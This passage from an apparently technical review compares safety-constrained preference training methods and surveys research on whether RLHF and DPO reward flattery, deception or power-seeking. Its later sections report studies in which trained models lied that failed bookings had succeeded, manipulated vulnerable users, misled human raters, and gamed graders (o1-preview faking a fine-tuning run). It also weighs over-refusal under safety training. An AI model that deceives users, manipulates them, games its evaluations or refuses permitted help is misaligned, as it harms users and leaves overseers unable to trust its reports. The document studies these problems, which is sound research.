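Constrained DPO keeps an explicit limit but loses the main convenience of DPO, because it still needs a reward model and a cost model. It also needs a full training run for each λ, and the policy can exceed the limit between measurements. Developers can avoid the repeated runs by finding λ before training, as Huang and colleagues do. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that doesn't train the policy. It estimates λ from a small set of prompts, then uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose among responses sampled from a frozen model.

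*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) instead runs DPO once for helpfulness and once for safety, with a fixed balance between them. When Peng and colleagues tried this method on Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost was 4.12, well above zero, and only 54% of responses were safe. The published version for Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −8.32. A fixed balance can therefore meet the limit on one model and miss it on another.

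SafeDPO needs neither scoring model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from a rule that the policy must never give an unsafe response, which amounts to giving such responses a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then keeps only safe responses and divides the probability among them as RLHF would. To train towards it, SafeDPO edits the preference pairs:

| Safety labels | What happens to the pair |
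|---|---|
| Preferred response is safe | Stays as it is |
| Preferred response is unsafe, rejected one is safe | Switches order |
| Both responses are unsafe | Leaves the dataset |

In the drain example, A and B now both beat C every time, while comparisons between A and B stay the same. At β = 1, the best policy gives A 31.5%, B 68.5% and C 0%. When every comparison favours the same response, DPO tends to keep widening the margin without limit. This is useful here because the margin between a safe and an unsafe response should be infinite.

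That margin grows slowly, so Kim and colleagues subtract a constant Δ from it in the loss whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. They prove that this doesn't change the optimum, but it does change the speed of training. Once the margin reaches 5, ordinary DPO gives a label a weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.5 when Δ = 5. *BSO* (2026) calls Δ a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the constrained objective.

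SafeDPO has no limit for developers to adjust and does not score severity, so a mildly risky answer and a catastrophic one get the same label. It also makes no use of comparisons between two harmful answers. Labelling mistakes matter more than they do under an average limit. If raters had wrongly marked B as unsafe, the best policy would always refuse. In a presentation of the work, Kim and colleagues report that nearly 100% of responses were safe, but that this strictness comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

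### Limits on reward

Moskovitz and colleagues limit reward scores. This can catch failures that a cost limit misses, because a response can become worse without becoming dangerous.

In the drain example, B's share is highest when the average reward is 1. Capping the average at 1 gives B 47.2% and A and C 26.4% each, and lowering β no longer shifts probability towards C. The cap stops training at the best point it reaches, but it can't correct the reward model's mistake about C. Developers also need an independent measure of quality to find where to set the cap.

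### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used a different approach for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company had previously trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. This worked badly when a user's intent was unclear. The earlier model o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused when the same request was worded more suspiciously.

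Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. One model scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In the drain example, suppose the helpfulness scores are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C, and the safety scores are 1, 1 and 0. The rewards are then 0.2, 0.8 and 0. A refusal that also recommended a plumber might earn 0.5. A response that scores zero on either measure earns nothing, however high its other score is. There is also no shared allowance for harm, so safe answers elsewhere can't make room for a harmful one.

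The paper describes the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores doesn't enforce a strict limit, because helpfulness can still compensate for minor violations. A response with scores of 1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety would earn 0.9, more than the perfectly safe B.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

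| Comparison | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training reduced the share of clearly unsafe responses by a third in the controlled comparison. The failures also became less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, automated grading rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole improvement.

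The evidence on over-refusal is less direct. The biological set of 620 prompts included harmless requests that looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised average helpfulness on the whole set by about half a point on a four-point scale, with no loss of safety. But this average covers all safe responses, and a refusal with useful advice scores higher than a bare one, so some of the gain may come from better refusals rather than fewer. On openly malicious prompts, where refusing is usually right, helpfulness rose by more than a point.

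The controlled experiment used refusal training as its baseline, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than a cost limit. The gains also can't be credited to the reward formula alone, because Yuan and colleagues changed the example answers used in supervised tuning, which taught the model to offer partial help or alternatives before reinforcement learning began.

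## Do the objectives differ in how far they favour flattery, deception or power-seeking?

Raters usually judge a response by reading it, so a response can win by looking good even if it isn't. According to an argument debated on the forum LessWrong in 2024, DPO and PPO-based RLHF therefore both favour flattery, exaggeration and convincing errors, but neither favours power-seeking, which here means gaining resources, access or influence that nobody meant the model to have.

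### Why raters might reward flattery but not power-seeking

Someone comparing two answers rarely acts on both to see what happens. They imagine the results of each and pick the answer whose imagined results they like better. Training therefore favours the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p_{\text{rater}}(\omega \mid x,y)}\big[u(\omega)\big]$$

Here ω is an outcome, $u$ is how much the rater likes it, and $p_{\text{rater}}$ gives the outcomes the rater expects, which may differ from what would actually happen. In the drain example, raters expect the dangerous answer C to clear the drain, so they score it highest. If they had mixed the cleaners themselves before scoring, they would have scored C lowest.

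A misleading answer only has to convince the rater until the rater has chosen, whereas a plan to gain power has to work in the world, and raters can object to it first. If an answer about a drain included a request for the user's email password, most raters would mark it down. Raters also wouldn't carry out a plan that was too complicated to understand, so they wouldn't reward it for succeeding.

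Training also can't reinforce a behaviour that the policy never produces. If a plan has ten steps and the policy gets each one right by chance one time in a hundred, it would complete the plan once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The policy could learn the plan only if partial progress earned reward, which would require raters to recognise and approve of that progress.

This applies whether or not the developers train a separate reward model. A reward model can give high scores to responses that raters would reject, but it still scores text, as does a cost model trained on safe and unsafe labels.

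### When the argument stops applying

The argument assumes that raters judge text rather than results, that they can follow the whole task, and that the model gets its abilities mainly by imitating people. Commenters in the discussion challenge each assumption.

In one reply, the raters and the objective stay the same, but the model can reason privately for six hours, with a copy of the internet, before it writes anything. Its first attempt to seize power might then succeed without practice. This can't be predicted from the formula, because the raters have never scored anything like it and could not mark it down afterwards. The argument's defender thought this most likely in a system that had first learned by a method other than imitation, such as playing against copies of itself. In that case, the earlier training would have favoured power-seeking, and RLHF would only have failed to remove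 it.

Another reply is that training strengthens the algorithms inside a network that contribute to a behaviour, and different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. An honest system and a perfect deceiver give identical answers during training, so they earn identical rewards. This resembles the earlier result that two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. By analogy, if honest mechanisms start out 99 times as influential as deceptive ones, perfect ratings would leave that ratio unchanged. The comparison is loose because the result concerns responses, not mechanisms, but it identifies a real limit. The argument's defender accepted that RLHF doesn't reliably remove power-seeking that comes from elsewhere.

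The participants also agreed that developers would eventually train on outputs too complex for people to evaluate, and would score results instead. Developers already score results when they reward coding agents for passing tests. The actual outcome then replaces $p_{\text{rater}}$ in the formula. A model can earn reward by gaining extra access or resources that help with the task, even if no rater would have approved.

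The behaviour that the feedback rewards matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Outcome scores suit online training, because someone has to run the policy's output to see what it does. But developers can turn those scores into preference pairs, and training on them with DPO would favour the same successful behaviour.

### What training rewards and what the model pursues

Even if an objective rewards some behaviour, the trained model need not pursue the reward itself. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of seeking the button, because training has reinforced only putting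 rubbish away. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks the goal.

The same ambiguity applies to flattery. A model may flatter out of habit, because flattering answers were preferred in the past, or as a means to approval. If a user promised a thumbs-up only for harsh criticism, a model that flatters out of habit would still flatter, whereas one that seeks approval would criticise.

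Turner notes that he had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would affect his argument. This gap is important because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders, so further training could strengthen reasoning about them from the first step. DPO has a similar problem, because a policy could fit preference pairs by modelling what raters like, even with no reward signal to pursue.

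The strongest reply is in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns more reward, training favours motives that track reward more closely over the obedient motive that developers intended. Training may also favour a reward-seeking motive over a collection of habits in an unfamiliar environment, where no existing habit fits but the reward-seeking motive already leads to high-scoring actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about what the reward is for.

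These are reasons to take reward-seeking seriously, but they don't make it the default. *The behavioral selection model* also accepts that real training stops well short of the optimum, and that many models probably finish training without trying the hacks that would have scored best. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each may be enough to score well. The result then depends on the model's starting habits as well as the objective.

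### Flattery in the preference data

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is the best-studied of these behaviours. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports it in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. To look for the cause, the researchers described pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF by 23 features and used a regression to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

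Agreement isn't always a fault, however, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They measured the gap between how often the preferred response agreed more than its rival and how often it agreed less:

| Dataset | Agreed more | Agreed less | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
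|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, this preference is strongest when the user's moral claim is wrong. Community Alignment, which collected comparisons from annotators in five countries, slightly favours correction in those cases. DPO and a reward model would both learn these differences, so changing the dataset could change how sycophantic a model is, even with the same objective.

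Bhattacharjee and colleagues also held the objective fixed and changed the judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a language model to score its answers. Some scoring instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and others played down the same values. After 1,000 steps, the first kind produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

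Some of the pressure towards flattery arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

A small bias in the data can become a larger one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. In the notation used for the best policy under a KL penalty, training changes the probability of agreement by

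$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A(y),\ e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. Suppose the user who asks about the drain is sure that mixing cleaners is safe, and only response C agrees. With the usual rewards and β = 1, the covariance is 0.506 and $Z$ is 2.33, so the probability of agreement rises by 21.8 percentage points, from 10% to 31.8%.

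With a strong KL penalty, training makes agreement with the user more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections, and less common if they score lower. With a weaker penalty, a few extreme scores can reverse this effect. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses agree with the user and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score −1 and 10% score 4. Training with a penalty coefficient of β = 5 reduces agreement slightly, to 19%, but training with β = 1 raises it to 59%.

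Shapira and colleagues then trace the average reward gap to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correction. Frequent mild preferences for agreement may not be enough to make the gap positive. If raters favour agreement 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is about −0.1, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy.

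They suggest that the bias may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many ways for the gap to confirm it.

To measure the gap in practice, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

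None of these tests used DPO. The formula still applies to DPO with accurate preference rates, since the two methods share an optimum. Hard labels could change this, because if agreement won the only comparison for a prompt, DPO would keep raising the odds of agreement. Labels from similar prompts where correction won would counteract this if the network generalises between them.

The paper's proposed remedy is close to a cost limit. Among policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, it chooses the one closest to the RLHF solution. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing response. For the drain user, λ would be 1.43, and the resulting policy is the same as under a cost limit that counts agreement as the cost and is set relative to the reference model.

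An ordinary harm limit wouldn't necessarily have this effect. If raters mark only dangerous content as unsafe, praise for a terrible poem doesn't count towards the limit. The proposed limit needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors by implying agreement or presenting only one side. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the limit, though they cite earlier work in which a fixed penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$.

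Sycophancy also grew worse in a deployed model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible in 2025. Shapira and colleagues cite company accounts attributing such a regression to too much weight on short-term preference signals. This again concerns which feedback the developers used and how heavily they weighted it, so it doesn't compare one objective with another.

### Misleading the raters

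Flattery appeals to what users already believe. A policy can also earn approval by making its errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with PPO on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a program, and experienced programmers had ten minutes. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones:

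| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the reading task, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong programs often passed every test the human evaluators wrote.

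When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. These models were also trained by reinforcement learning on freshly sampled answers, so the problem came from the reward.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The human study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but the bugs make it much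 weaker evidence about what a sound RLHF pipeline would produce.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found manipulation in models trained without a separate reward model. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses instead of pairs. In each round, language models playing users rated conversations with the latest policy, and the researchers trained the policy on those ratings.

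The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviours that suited each setting:

- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

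In the last setting, the simulated user acted on the advice, enjoyed the result and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so training rewarded the policy for changing what the user did as well as for what it wrote. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows how feedback on consequences can reward influence over people.

When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the policy learned to recognise them from cues in their background and manipulated them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why making susceptible users rare doesn't prevent the manipulation. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the rarity of these users affects how quickly the policy learns the behaviour but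 not whether the behaviour is optimal for them.

A limit on average cost could miss the same problem, because safe answers to the other 98% of users would offset the harmful ones. Limits on individual harmful answers or on the worst answers would work better here, provided the cost model detected the manipulation.

Harmful behaviour may be difficult to recognise. Williams and colleagues mixed publicly available safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, with little effect. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the policy behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

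Expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly imitates its own best-rated responses, gave similar results in preliminary tests. The researchers expect manipulation under any method that optimises imperfect feedback well enough. They didn't run ordinary offline DPO, though, and their results may depend on having collected ratings of the policy's own latest responses in every round. A fixed dataset from another model might contain few manipulative answers to reinforce. Training on conversations of up to ten turns didn't significantly increase harm compared with one or two turns, but it was unstable, so this is weak evidence about how a better long-horizon method would behave.

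### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

In coding tasks, a program can supply the reward, so nobody needs to approve of the solution. The 2025 post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects cases where models cheated in ways that took planning. For example, the evaluator METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tuned a model. After several failures, o1-preview made the script copy the original model and add random noise to imitate the effect of training. METR found attempts at reward hacking in 1 to 2% of the tasks it gave to o3.

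The post notes that nearly all its examples come from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning, which may teach models to persist and to pay attention to how graders work. Those models were also more capable than earlier ones, which would have found many of the hacks too difficult. The post leaves open whether learning to hack makes a model more likely to seek power.

In a related study from November 2025, Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding environments from its own production training, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Models that discovered ways to cheat in these environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations that the coding reward had never scored.

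Here a reward for one kind of behaviour also strengthened others. This is a problem for the argument about raters, which considers only the behaviour that raters see and reward. *The behavioral selection model* describes a model from Anthropic that hacked in coding tasks but behaved well in chat, so ordinary conversations would be a poor test for the problem. It also discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the reward the same but change the training instructions to match what it actually favours, so that taking a shortcut no longer means disobeying. If the method prevents wider misalignment, what a model learns from a reward depends on the instructions that accompany it.

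Anthropic's result concerns online training with a reward that models could cheat. It doesn't show whether the effects of DPO on recorded examples of the same cheating would spread in the same way, or whether a penalty for detected cheating would stop the spread.

### The missing comparisons

None of these experiments trains the same starting model on the same feedback with DPO, with RLHF and under a cost limit, and then measures flattery, deception or power-seeking; none includes a cost limit. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* comes closest to a matched test, with a series of small experiments on reducing sycophancy in a model that was already sycophantic. It reports that DPO reduced the flattery in the model's answers but left its internal representation of sycophancy intact, while IPO changed the network more deeply and had the worst effect on behaviour. Because these experiments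 tested ways to remove flattery, they can't show which objective would create more of it.

A comparison would also have to apply each objective to the same starting model, because some misbehaviour arises before preference training. The discussion of *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* traces pride, jealousy and trolling to pretraining or supervised tuning rather than to DPO or reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

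Comparing the methods at equal values of β wouldn't be fair either, because they can end at very different distances from the reference model. A study might therefore find more sycophancy with one method only because that method moved the policy further.
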